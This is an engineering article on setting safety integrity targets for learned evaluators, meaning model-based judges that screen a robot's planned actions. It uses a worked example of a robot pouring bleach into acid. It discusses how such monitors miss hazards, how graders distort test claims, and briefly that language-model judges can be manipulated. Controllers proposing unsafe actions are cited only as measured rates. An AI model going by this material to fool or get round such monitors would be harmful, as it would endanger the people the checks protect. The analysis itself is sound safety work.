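# Safety integrity targets and certification for learned evaluators of robot actions

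## Safety integrity levels and what a learned evaluator does

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades that state how reliably a protective function on a machine or plant must work. The grades are defined in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Engineers apply the standard to emergency shut-down systems, railway signals, crane load indicators and the guards on factory machinery. A learned evaluator is a trained model, often a language or vision-language model, that reads a record of a robot's planned or executed actions and classifies them as safe or hazardous. When that verdict decides whether the robot may continue, the evaluator does a job that engineers used to give to relays, light curtains and scanners, and an assessor will want to know how often it fails. The SILs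 provide numerical targets for failure, but it is unclear whether those targets suit a trained model.

Safety in this engineering sense is a matter of degree. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe once that risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting. Safeguards reduce the risk to that level, and the more a safeguard has to reduce it, the more reliable the safeguard has to be. A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies that required reliability.

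### One safety function, from trigger to stop

An industrial robot arm can have a laser scanner at its base. The scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. In a layout from the sensor manufacturer SICK's brochure *Safe Robotics Area Protection* (2021), a safety controller slows the robot when a worker steps into an outer zone and stops it when the worker reaches an inner one.

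That stop is a *safety function*, a function that brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. Under the current edition of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, the designer has to specify the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted time between the two and how often the trigger will occur, among other items. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), published by the German accident insurers' body DGUV, lists them all.

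Engineers specify what a safety function must do separately from how likely it must be to work, which they call its safety integrity. The introductory guide to the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), illustrates this with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do, which is to apply the brake before the cover has lifted more than 5 mm and bring the blade to rest within a second. The risk assessment determines the required safety integrity, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it and how often someone lifts the cover.

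A *demand* occurs each time a worker steps into the arm's inner zone and the safety function has to act. A *dangerous failure* leaves the function unable to respond to a demand. For example, the scanner's output may stick at "clear", or the contacts that should cut the motor's power may weld shut. Other faults stop the arm when nobody is there, as when dust settles on the scanner's window. These reduce production but don't injure anyone. IEC 61508 classes a fault that causes such a spurious stop as a *safe failure*, according to the definition that Schneider Electric reproduces.

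A SIL applies to a whole safety function, not to a single device, as IEC (2022) explains in its overview of the standard. Here the function runs from the scanner through the controller to the brakes, so a SIL 2 scanner does not give a SIL 2 stop if it is connected to a brake that jams.

### The numbers behind the levels

A dangerous failure can stay hidden until the function is needed. If the scanner fails on Monday and nobody enters the zone until Thursday, nobody is harmed before Thursday. For a function that rarely has to act, the useful measure is therefore the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function has already failed when a demand comes. When a function faces demands all day, an accident can follow a fault almost immediately, so the useful measure is how often faults occur, given as the average frequency of dangerous failure per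 hour (PFH). Under IEC 61508, a function operates in low-demand mode if it faces at most one demand a year, and in high-demand or continuous mode if it faces more.

It helps to see how engineers arrive at a PFD. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, compute it as a mean unavailability, the average share of time in which the function could not act. The simplest version fits on one line. Let hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and let technicians test the device every T hours and repair what they find. A failure falls, on average, halfway through a test interval, so the device stays dead for about T/2 hours, and

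PFD ≈ λT / 2.

One of the paper's parameter sets has 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ hidden dangerous failures an hour and a test every 4,383 hours (half a year). If the test finds every fault, the PFD is about 0.003. Brissaud and Oliveira assume that the test finds only 90% of them. By the same rough method, the remaining 10% accumulate over the eight years of their calculation and raise the PFD to about 0.007. Both figures assume a constant λ.

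Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, sets out the bands for both modes, and IEC gives the risk reduction that goes with each level:

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high or continuous demand), per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | > 10,000 to ≤ 100,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | > 1,000 to ≤ 10,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
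| 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | > 100 to ≤ 1,000 | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | > 10 to ≤ 100 | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reduction factor is 1/PFD. In IEC's example, an unprotected hazard kills one person about every ten years, and a safety function with a factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years. Each level covers a factor of ten. In the hourly column, SIL 1 begins at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation, and SIL 4 ends at one in a billion hours. The hourly figures are smaller than the per-demand figures by a factor of 10⁴, roughly the number of hours in a year, so the two columns give about the same failure rate at one demand a year.

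Machine builders mostly use ISO 13849-1 instead. In a 2012–2013 survey cited by the German institute for occupational safety (IFA, 2017), 90% of 715 respondents used it. The standard's performance levels (PL) run from a to e. It has no low-demand column because it covers only functions that are needed more than once a year.

| PL | PFH, per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | none |
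| b | ≥ 3 × 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The bands in the table are from the 2015 edition. The 2023 edition renamed the quantity from "probability" to "average frequency" of dangerous failure per hour, which DGUV says is not a technical change. SIL 4 has no equivalent in the table because, as IFA explains, machinery does not pose risks that require it.

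A component's failure rate alone does not determine its safety level. For one safety scanner, SICK's data sheet *MICS3-CBAZ40EN1* (2026) gives 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour over a mission time of 20 years. A thousand such scanners running day and night would produce about 0.7 dangerous failures a year. This rate falls in the band for PL e and SIL 3, but SICK rates the scanner one step lower, at PL d and SIL 2. A performance level also carries requirements on structure, fault detection, software and systematic failures, and a good failure rate cannot make up for a shortfall in those. The target applies to the whole safety function, so the designer adds the PFH of the scanner, controller and brakes, and the total has to fit the target. This scanner accounts for 8% of the PFH that PL d allows.

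### Random and systematic failures

A figure like 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ describes *random hardware failure*, meaning failure caused by physical wear or damage, such as welded contacts, cracked solder or aged capacitors. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but a manufacturer with records of a hundred thousand relays can predict fairly well how many will fail next year. The λ in the formula above is the rate of these failures.

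A *systematic failure* comes from a fault in specification, design or (for a model) training, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. The International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia names "some particular combination of inputs" as one trigger. Replacing the part does not help because the new part has the same fault. Removing the fault requires changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating method or the documentation.

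Carrone illustrates the difference with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer that could not hold it, and the guidance unit shut down. The back-up unit, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. About 39 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course and broke up. The back-up would have been an excellent safeguard against a worn-out component, but it could not protect against a software fault that both units shared. A failure rate per hour also makes little sense for this software, because the conversion would fail whenever a flight produced a number that large, and only then.

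Carrone concludes that probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic faults, and that all software faults are systematic because software does not wear out. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, quotes a similar statement from the aviation software guidance DO-178C, that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

IEC 61508 therefore treats random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. For random hardware failures, the designer calculates a PFD or PFH and compares it with the table. For systematic failures, the SIL determines how strictly the developers have to work, and tables in the standard match design methods, tests and management processes to each level. Even SIL 1 requires a quality system, repeatable and documented development, thorough verification and independent assessment, and higher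 levels require more rigour. According to Carrone, the match between methods and levels is a set of value judgements. Carrone adds that good development gives the developer a reason for confidence but does not guarantee that a system reaches its level, and that even if the system did reach it, nobody could prove that it had.

IEC presents the importance of systematic failures in complex systems as the driver behind the SIL concept. Designers in the 1970s had concentrated on random hardware failures. IEC also cites a British Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. The sample is small, but about two thirds of these failures were in place before the system entered service, and no calculation with the failure rate λ would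 have found them.

### From camera frames to a verdict

Another example is a mobile manipulator (an arm on a wheeled base) that fetches, pours, wipes and puts things away in a laboratory. It does 20 tasks an hour, most of them routine. Someone tells it to empty the bottle by the sink into the grey bucket. The bottle holds bleach and the bucket holds an acid descaler from an earlier job, so mixing them releases chlorine gas. The arm stays within its speed and force limits, nobody is in the scanner's zone, and the same movement would be harmless if the bucket held water.

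Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, distinguish *decision safety*, the appropriateness of an action in its context, from *action safety*, which covers collisions, joint limits and contact forces. A physical safety filter cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given situation. Kim and colleagues propose a "decision gate" that screens each plan before the robot carries it out and sends rejected plans back for replanning, with a separate gate to enforce the physical limits. Language-model judges are one existing method for screening plans, but they warn that these judges can hallucinate, be manipulated and get markedly worse in unfamiliar conditions. Their position paper makes a good case that the decision gate is needed, but leaves open how well any present model would perform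 as one.

On the bucket task, the evaluator starts with the *action trace*, which the robot's software assembles. The trace contains the instruction in words, the plan as a list of steps (grasp the bottle, move to the bucket, tilt, hold for ten seconds), camera images, the vision system's labels for the objects, and a log of earlier tasks. For a finished run, it also contains the joint positions, forces and images recorded over time. The evaluator can use only what the trace contains. If the log begins with the current task, the trace has no record of the descaler, and the evaluator can't tell from a picture of a grey bucket whether it holds descaler or water.

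The software then sends the model a prompt whose wording an engineer has fixed in advance. A typical prompt contains the plan, its context, and a two-choice question about whether carrying out the plan could injure someone or cause fire or toxic fumes. The wording determines what counts as a hazard, so a question that mentions only collisions and spills leaves out gas.

Some evaluators then give their verdict by generating the word "safe" or "hazardous", perhaps after a few lines of reasoning. Others produce a hazard score between 0 and 1, which is converted to a verdict using a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazards but also stops more harmless tasks. The designer also needs a rule for when the model runs out of time or gives an unusable reply. Carrone describes a fail-safe design in which a loss of power or signal puts the system in its safe state. The same principle suggests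 treating a missing verdict as "hazardous".

### Three error rates from one table

Suppose that a team runs the evaluator on 10,000 traces, equal to 500 hours of the robot's work, and that human experts establish the truth about each one. The counts are illustrative:

| | Verdict "hazardous" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous traces | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe traces | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
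| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of hazardous traces that the evaluator judges safe (10 of 100, or 10%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe traces that it judges hazardous (198 of 9,900, or 2%). The *false omission rate* is the share of its "safe" verdicts that are wrong (10 of 9,712, or about 0.1%).

The miss rate and the false omission rate have the same ten traces in the numerator, but they differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the evaluator's "safe" verdicts are correct, and a buyer could easily take this to mean that it catches 99.9% of hazards. The figure is high largely because hazards are rare. If they were ten times as common, the same evaluator's false omission rate would rise to 1.1%. Accuracy is an even worse guide. A program that labelled every trace "safe" would miss every hazard but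 still be right on 99% of these traces, compared with 97.9% for the evaluator.

In the older vocabulary of functional safety, a hazardous action that the evaluator must catch is a demand, a miss is a dangerous failure, and a false alarm resembles a safe failure. The miss rate has the form of a PFD, because both give the probability of failure when a demand occurs. If it were treated as a PFD, a miss rate of 10% would fall just outside SIL 1.

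One obstacle is the demand rate. If one task in a hundred is hazardous, the robot meets a demand every five hours. Even at one in 10,000, it would meet one every 500 hours, still far more often than the limit of once a year. The hourly column therefore applies, and the miss rate can't be compared with it until it is combined with the frequency of hazards. Lohn showed in 2020 how demanding hourly targets can be for a model that issues many verdicts. At ten images a second, an image classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay within 10⁻³ failures an hour, a target near the lenient end of the aviation scale. The classifiers he used are long out of date, but the arithmetic still holds. His calculation counts every wrong label as a failure, whereas for an evaluator only the misses are dangerous.

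The other obstacle, which is harder to remove, is that a PFD describes a device that is unable to work for part of the time, whereas the evaluator runs all the time and misses particular scenes. Perhaps all ten missed traces show an acid in an unlabelled container. Given one of those traces again, the model will probably give the same answer, as the Ariane software would have done with the same number. The computer it runs on can have random hardware failures, but the misses are systematic failures. Their share changes with the mix of scenes, so the 10% applies only to this evaluator on this collection of traces. The prescribed development techniques do not solve this either, because the software section of the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI, as DGUV points out.

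### Stopping the robot, or scoring it

A learned evaluator can have two different roles. A *runtime evaluator* gives a verdict that can stop or change the robot's action before harm occurs. If it wrongly judges a pour safe, the error leads directly to an accident: the robot pours, and the chlorine reaches whoever is at the sink unless a fume hood removes it or a colleague intervenes. A correct verdict can also arrive too late. SICK lists a response time of 95 milliseconds for its scanner, while a large model that reads several images and writes out its reasoning may need seconds. So the evaluator has to judge the plan before the robot starts moving, or the robot has to pause at a point where pausing is harmless.

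False alarms cause harm more slowly. The table shows 198 in 500 hours, which is about one needless stop every two and a half hours and more than two thirds of all stops. Staff who have to clear these stops will look for a way to switch the evaluator off. Machine guards have long had the same problem, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when an arm freezes while holding a pan over a flame.

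A *test grader* scores recorded or simulated runs and cannot stop the robot. It performs no safety function and faces no demands, so the SIL table does not apply to it directly. Its errors can still hurt people indirectly. Suppose a developer runs a new version of the robot's control model through 10,000 simulated tasks, and staff review every run that the grader marks as hazardous. With the counts above, they review 288 runs, clear 198 and confirm 90, and nobody reviews the other 9,712. If the ten hazardous runs among those 9,712 all involve acid in unlabelled containers, the test report shows no hazard of that kind, and the developer releases the version with the fault.

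For this use, the false omission rate matters because it measures the share of hazardous runs among those that nobody will review. That share is about one in a thousand. A robot that does 20 tasks an hour and behaves as it did in simulation will therefore have one of these undetected hazardous runs about every 50 hours, as will every other robot with the same software. If the developer also uses the grader's model as the runtime evaluator, these are the scenes in which it is most likely to repeat the mistaken "safe" rating.

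## Setting the required error rates from tolerable risk

A runtime evaluator has to meet a target for dangerous failures per hour (PFH), but a test team measures a miss rate, which has no unit of time. The demand rate connects the two. If a robot proposes D hazardous actions an hour and the evaluator misses a fraction m of them, D × m hazardous actions get through each hour. This product has to stay below L, the frequency of dangerous failure that the required level permits, so the miss rate can be at most about L/D. Accurate values for L and D are hard to find, because a designer can be wrong by a factor of ten in either without noticing.

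### From a named hazard to a required level

The designer starts with one hazard, described narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether a given scene contains it. For example, "the robot combines chemicals that release toxic gas" is specific enough, but "unsafe pouring" is too vague. The designer then derives the safety function from the hazard. In this example, the evaluator checks the plan before the robot tilts the bottle, and if the verdict is "hazardous", the robot sets the bottle down upright and calls a person.

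Handing someone a knife blade first is a different hazard from the chemical one, with a different injury and frequency. An evaluator that screens for both performs two safety functions, each with its own safety integrity level, demand rate and permitted miss rate. If the team averages the two miss rates, a low rate for knives can hide a high rate for chemicals.

The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and how likely they are to avoid harm. Machine designers usually rate these factors with a scoring table or a decision tree. HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels* describes how one such method was developed, which IEC accepted for an annex to IEC 62061, the machinery standard that uses SILs. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels and, as the German industry association ZVEI points out, determines the required risk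 reduction differently. A designer should therefore follow one of the two standards throughout.

IEC's *Assignment of a safety integrity requirements* (2022) sets out the logic common to these tools. Its parameters include a tolerable risk limit, exposure, the chance of avoiding harm and the demand rate. It also allows designers to override the calculated result for good reasons. In the car industry's table, which Lohn reproduces from ISO 26262, a life-threatening injury, high exposure and a situation that the driver cannot control together require level D, the strictest of four. If one of these ratings drops by a step, the level falls to C, and if two drop by a step each, it falls to B.

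Chlorine can damage the lungs permanently, people work in the laboratory for most of the day, and someone bent over the sink may inhale the gas before noticing it. Suppose the assessment gives SIL 2, so L, taken at the upper edge of the band, is 10⁻⁶ per hour. A team that rated the injury as less severe might get SIL 1 and an L of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

### How often the evaluator has to act

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a set of guidelines on safety-related control systems, equates the demand rate with the rate of events that would cause harm if the safety function did not intervene. It adds that this rate may be lower than the rate at which the function is triggered. The difference is large for an evaluator, because a false alarm triggers a stop but isn't a demand. There is also no demand when the bucket holds acid but the robot's controller (the model that plans its actions) detects this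 and does not pour.

The demand rate is therefore a product of three factors: the number of tasks an hour, the share of scenes that contain the hazard, and the share of those scenes in which the controller proposes the hazardous action. The laboratory robot does 20 tasks an hour. If 1 scene in 500 contains a latent hazard (one that the instruction does not mention) and the controller acts unsafely in half of those,

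D = 20 × 1/500 × 1/2 = 0.02 an hour,

or one demand every 50 hours. One half is a realistic figure for current controllers. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, found a rate of 47% across six models that controlled a simulated arm.

The robot's log gives the number of tasks, and tests of the controller give the last factor. The share of hazardous scenes is usually the least certain of the three because people have to inspect scenes to estimate it. If the team audits 5,000 scenes and finds ten hazardous ones, its best estimate is 1 in 500, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 1,040 to 1 in 270. A careful designer uses the pessimistic end, which nearly doubles D.

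### Dividing one by the other

With D at 0.02 an hour, SIL 2 permits a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ / 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 20,000 hazardous actions. SIL 1 permits 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000. An evaluator with a 10% miss rate, like the one in the earlier illustrative table, would let a hazardous action through every 500 hours. Its miss rate would be 200 times the SIL 1 limit and 2,000 times the SIL 2 limit.

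The dependence on D may surprise an engineer who is used to scanners. When a scanner is in constant use, its accident rate follows its breakdown rate and hardly changes if the demands double. Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* that the rate of hazardous events depends on the rate of demands only in low-demand mode. An evaluator combines features of both modes. It faces frequent demands but fails on a share of them, so its accident rate doubles when the demands double.

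Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, proposed the same calculation for machine-learning components in general. They took it from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, which appeared as IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019). Their formula is

P > 1 − L/D,

where L is the upper limit of the PFH for the required level, D is the rate at which the component has to act, and P is the probability that its output is safe. For an evaluator, 1 − P is the miss rate, so the formula amounts to m < L/D.

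The paper's example is a distance measurement whose errors follow a bell curve. The designer decides how large an error is still safe, and P is the probability that an error falls within that range. An evaluator's verdict has no such range because it is either right or wrong. For example, "safe" is the wrong verdict for a bucket of acid. The formula still applies to verdicts, but the designer can't treat small errors as acceptable.

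The specification also has performance classes with preset values for P. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, SIL 3 corresponds to class E, which requires P to exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Since SIL 3 permits at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, a designer who uses that value is assuming four demands an hour, which may not match the machine being designed. The laboratory robot's evaluator receives only 0.02 demands an hour, and at that rate SIL 3 would permit a miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 200 times the rate class E allows.

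Morikawa and Matsubara named lack of experience as the main difficulty with their proposal. They noted that few people used the specification and asked each industry to discuss whether it suits machine learning. They also believed that the functional safety standards of the time did not allow a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. A team can use the formula to set a target, but an assessor may still refuse to accept a probability as evidence.

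IEC is turning the specification into a full standard. The draft, which a standards catalogue lists under its Slovenian title, *Varnost strojev* (IEC, 2026), went to a vote that closed on 1 May 2026. One of its tables gives minimum decision probabilities at a high demand rate. Another limits the loss of detection through environmental interference, which presumably includes fog and glare. Such interference is unrelated to wear, so the draft offers a precedent, though not a close one, for putting a number on failures that depend on the scene. The draft defines detection as determining the presence or value of a physical property, and being a bad place to pour bleach is not a physical property of a bucket.

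### The demand rate belongs to the controller

Two of the factors in D come from the workplace and the third comes from the controller, so changing the controller changes the evaluator's target even if the evaluator stays the same. The table varies only the controller, keeping 20 tasks an hour and one hazardous scene in 500.

| Controller's unsafe-action rate | D, per hour | Permitted miss rate, SIL 1 | Permitted miss rate, SIL 2 |
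|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0008 | 1.25 × 10⁻² | 1.25 × 10⁻³ |
| 50% | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 80% | 0.032 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first and last rows describe the same model. Alt measured an unsafe-action rate of 2% when the model answered questions about an imagined robot in chat, and 80% when it controlled the simulated arm. The permitted miss rate therefore differs 40-fold between the two rows.

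Suppose a team uses the chat figure to set a SIL 1 target of 1.25% and builds an evaluator that misses 1% of hazardous actions. The evaluator meets this target, but on the robot it lets hazardous actions through at a rate of 0.032 × 0.01 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, or about once every 3,100 hours. That is 32 times the SIL 1 limit and too high even for PL a, the lowest performance level. The evaluator's miss rate is still 1%, as measured, so the error comes entirely from the team's value for D.

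With 0.04 hazardous scenes an hour, SIL 2 requires the product of the controller's unsafe-action rate and the evaluator's miss rate to stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A team that can't reduce the miss rate any further can improve the controller instead, since halving its unsafe-action rate doubles the miss rate the evaluator is allowed. This works only if the miss rate is measured on the hazardous actions that the improved controller still proposes. It will have stopped proposing the obvious ones, which were probably the easiest for the evaluator to catch.

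Someone needs to be responsible for the target and redo the division whenever D changes. A software update, a new prompt or a move from the teaching laboratory to the chemical store can change D.

### Crediting a favourable circumstance once

Suppose the laboratory is empty for 80% of the robot's working hours. The risk assessor therefore chooses a lower exposure rating, which reduces the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The designer then estimates D, counting only the hazardous pours that happen while someone is in the room, because gas in an empty room harms nobody. This lowers D from 0.02 to 0.004 an hour. Together, the two steps permit a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ / 0.004 = 2.5 × 10⁻³, which is 50 times the original target, because they count the same empty hours twice. Counting those hours once would justify raising the permitted miss rate tenfold through the SIL or fivefold through D.

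It is easy to count exposure twice, because "harm would occur" in the definition of the demand rate D can be read as including the presence of a person. One general principle in IEC's 2022 report on assigning levels is that the parameters should be logically independent. The simplest way to follow it is to count every hazardous action in D, whether or not anyone is near, and to account for exposure only when choosing the level.

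Avoidability needs the same care. If the assessor assumes that staff will smell the chlorine and leave, the designer can't also count them as a human safeguard that catches the evaluator's misses. Exposure and avoidability can also be linked. Gas lingers, so a person who enters ten minutes after the pour is exposed too, and is less likely to avoid the gas because they didn't see the pour. Lohn similarly notes that more automation in cars leaves drivers less able to step in, which moves some systems to a stricter level.

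### Splitting the allowance

L covers the whole safety function, and the evaluator gets only part of it. Some of L goes to hardware faults in the cameras, the computer and the brakes, whose hourly rates the designer adds up in the usual way. The rest covers failures that occur as a share of demands, and misjudgement is only one of these. The trace may contain no sign of the hazard, or the verdict may be right but come too late to stop the arm. One possible split for SIL 2, with D at 0.02 an hour, is:

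| Cause of failure | Allowance per hour | Allowance per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults in sensing, computing and stopping | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| The trace contains no sign of the hazard | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The evaluator misjudges an adequate trace | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The stop comes too late or has no effect | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 10⁻⁶ | |

The evaluator's target has dropped only modestly, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The target in the second row is much harder to meet. If the task log omits the descaler in the bucket for one hazardous scene in a hundred, these omissions alone let through 2 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous actions an hour, 200 times the whole SIL 2 allowance. A better model won't fix this, but better record-keeping or a chemical sensor might.

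A test won't reveal this problem if the experts who label the traces see only what the evaluator sees, because they too will mark the descaler scene as safe. The experts have to label the scene itself for the omission to count as a miss.

### Repeated verdicts and replanning

An evaluator can judge the same pour several times, for example once a second for ten seconds. Its verdicts are not independent, because it works from the same task log and nearly identical images each time, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. If each verdict had a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplying would put the chance that all ten miss the hazard at 10⁻¹⁰, and the evaluator would appear to beat every target above.

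Suppose the 10% miss rate has two sources. In 6% of hazardous pours, the evaluator always misses because the container has no label. In the other 94%, it misses at random, with a chance of about 4.3% per verdict. Ten verdicts practically eliminate the random misses but do not reduce the 6%. The designer may claim only the miss rate per episode, measured on whole episodes.

The demand rate needs to be in the same unit, so the ten images of one pour count as one demand. Lohn's calculation for a classifier that processes ten images a second counts every image as a separate chance to fail, which is far too strict for a ten-second pour.

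Replanning can raise the miss rate per episode. In the decision gate that Kim and colleagues propose, a rejected plan goes back to the controller for another attempt. If the controller rewords the same pour four times and the robot executes the first version that passes, the evaluator has up to five chances to miss, and the miss rate per episode can be up to five times the rate per verdict. The designer can count every resubmission as a new demand, but requiring a person's approval after the first rejection is simpler.

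### The deadline

IEC's draft on protective sensors defines a "failure to danger" as one that leaves the sensor unable to perform its function within the stated response time. By that definition, an evaluator's correct verdict counts as a miss if it arrives after that time.

The designer finds the deadline by working backwards from the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. Suppose the evaluator receives the plan just as the arm starts to move, and the bottle tilts seven seconds later. If the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, the signal takes 0.1 seconds and the designer wants a one-second margin, the verdict has to arrive within 5.4 seconds. An average response time of three seconds is little evidence that verdicts will arrive in time often enough. If one verdict in a thousand takes longer than 5.4 seconds, perhaps because the server is busy, late verdicts alone amount to 20 times the 5 × 10⁻⁵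 that SIL 2 permits for all causes together.

The remedy is a hold point. The arm carries the bottle to the bucket, stops, and keeps the bottle upright until a "safe" verdict arrives. A slow server then delays the task but doesn't endanger anyone. Hold points work for hazards that are visible in the plan. They don't help with hazards that develop during the action, such as a container that starts to foam. For those, the evaluator has to be as fast as the process it monitors.

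### A budget for false alarms

No SIL limits false alarms, so designers have to set that limit themselves. Carmakers do something similar for automatic emergency braking. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives an illustrative requirement that a car brake needlessly at high speed at most once in 10,000 hours. An evaluator with a 2% false-alarm rate on 20 tasks an hour stops the robot needlessly 0.4 times an hour, 4,000 times the rate allowed for the car. A needless stop is much less dangerous in a laboratory than on a motorway, so the limit can be looser, but it should still be based on an estimate of what staff will tolerate.

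If operators will tolerate one needless stop per eight-hour shift, the evaluator can stop at most one in 160 safe tasks, a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. At the present rate of 2%, operators see about 20 false alarms for every hazardous action the robot proposes, and they will be tempted to override the stops.

An evaluator misses every unsafe action while it is switched off. If someone overrides it for 1% of the robot's working time, its effective miss rate is at least 1%, however good the model is. To keep the miss rate within 5 × 10⁻⁵ over a working year of 2,000 hours, the evaluator could be off for only six minutes, even if it missed nothing while it was on. Because false alarms can lead people to switch the evaluator off, a limit on false alarms belongs in the safety requirements alongside the miss rate.

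A single threshold on the hazard score controls both error rates, so meeting one budget makes the other harder to meet. In a rough model where the scores of safe and hazardous tasks follow two bell curves of equal width, an evaluator with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate separates the centres of the curves by about 3.3 standard deviations. If the designer lowers the threshold until the miss rate reaches 5 × 10⁻⁵, the evaluator will stop about 70% of all safe tasks. Meeting both budgets would take a separation of about 6.4 standard deviations. Real scores won't follow bell curves so far into the tails, so the exact percentages mean little. It is still safe to conclude that moving the threshold will not turn an evaluator with a 10% miss rate into a usable SIL 2 safety function.

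### What a grader's errors do to a claim about the robot

A test grader has no L/D, but its errors distort any claim about the robot that a developer bases on its results. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of such claims, which is that the failure rate, averaged over the scenarios the system will meet, is below a threshold θ. The designer of the runtime evaluator needs a claim of this kind. A demand rate of 0.02 an hour at 20 tasks an hour means the robot acts hazardously in 1 task in 1,000, and the developer's graded test runs are the obvious evidence for that figure.

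Suppose that the developer grades n simulated runs and finds no hazardous one. If the robot's true unsafe rate is q and the grader misses a share m of hazardous runs, each run has a probability q(1 − m) of being hazardous and getting caught. The chance of catching none in n runs is about e^(−nq(1−m)). This chance falls to 5% when nq(1 − m) reaches 3, so with 95% confidence

q < 3 / (n(1 − m)).

With a perfect grader, this is the statistician's "rule of three". Topan and colleagues use it to calculate that a target of one failure in 20,000 hours requires about 60,000 hours of error-free driving. They add that the test data must follow the distribution customers will encounter, and that the developer must account for the accuracy of every automated tool in the safety argument. The factor 1 − m accounts for the grader's misses.

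An imperfect grader weakens the bound less than one might expect. For 10,000 runs, a perfect grader gives a bound of 3.0 in 10,000, one that misses 10% of hazardous runs gives 3.3, and one that misses half gives 6. The grader could miss up to 70% and the runs would still support the claim of 1 in 1,000. Extra runs can make up for a mediocre grader, but nothing comparable can make up for a mediocre runtime evaluator.

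That holds only if m is the same for every type of hazard. In the earlier case, the grader caught 90 hazardous runs and missed ten, and the ten it missed all involved acid in unlabelled containers. If the developer fixes the behaviour behind the 90 and grades 10,000 runs of the new version, the grader catches nothing. With m at 10%, the formula puts the unsafe rate below 3.3 in 10,000, but the robot still pours bleach into unlabelled acid in ten of every 10,000 runs, about three times that limit.

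The 10% miss rate was correct when the team measured it, because one hazardous run in ten was of the type that the grader can't detect. The repairs eliminated the other types, so every remaining hazardous run in the new version is of that type, and the miss rate is 100%. Any team that fixes what its grader flags will shift the mix of hazardous runs in this direction, and the grader will flag fewer runs while missing a larger share of the hazardous ones.

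The error also affects the runtime evaluator. Its designer would calculate a demand rate of at most 0.0067 an hour from 3.3 in 10,000 runs, and permit a miss rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for SIL 2. The true demand rate is 0.02 an hour, so the correct limit on the miss rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵.

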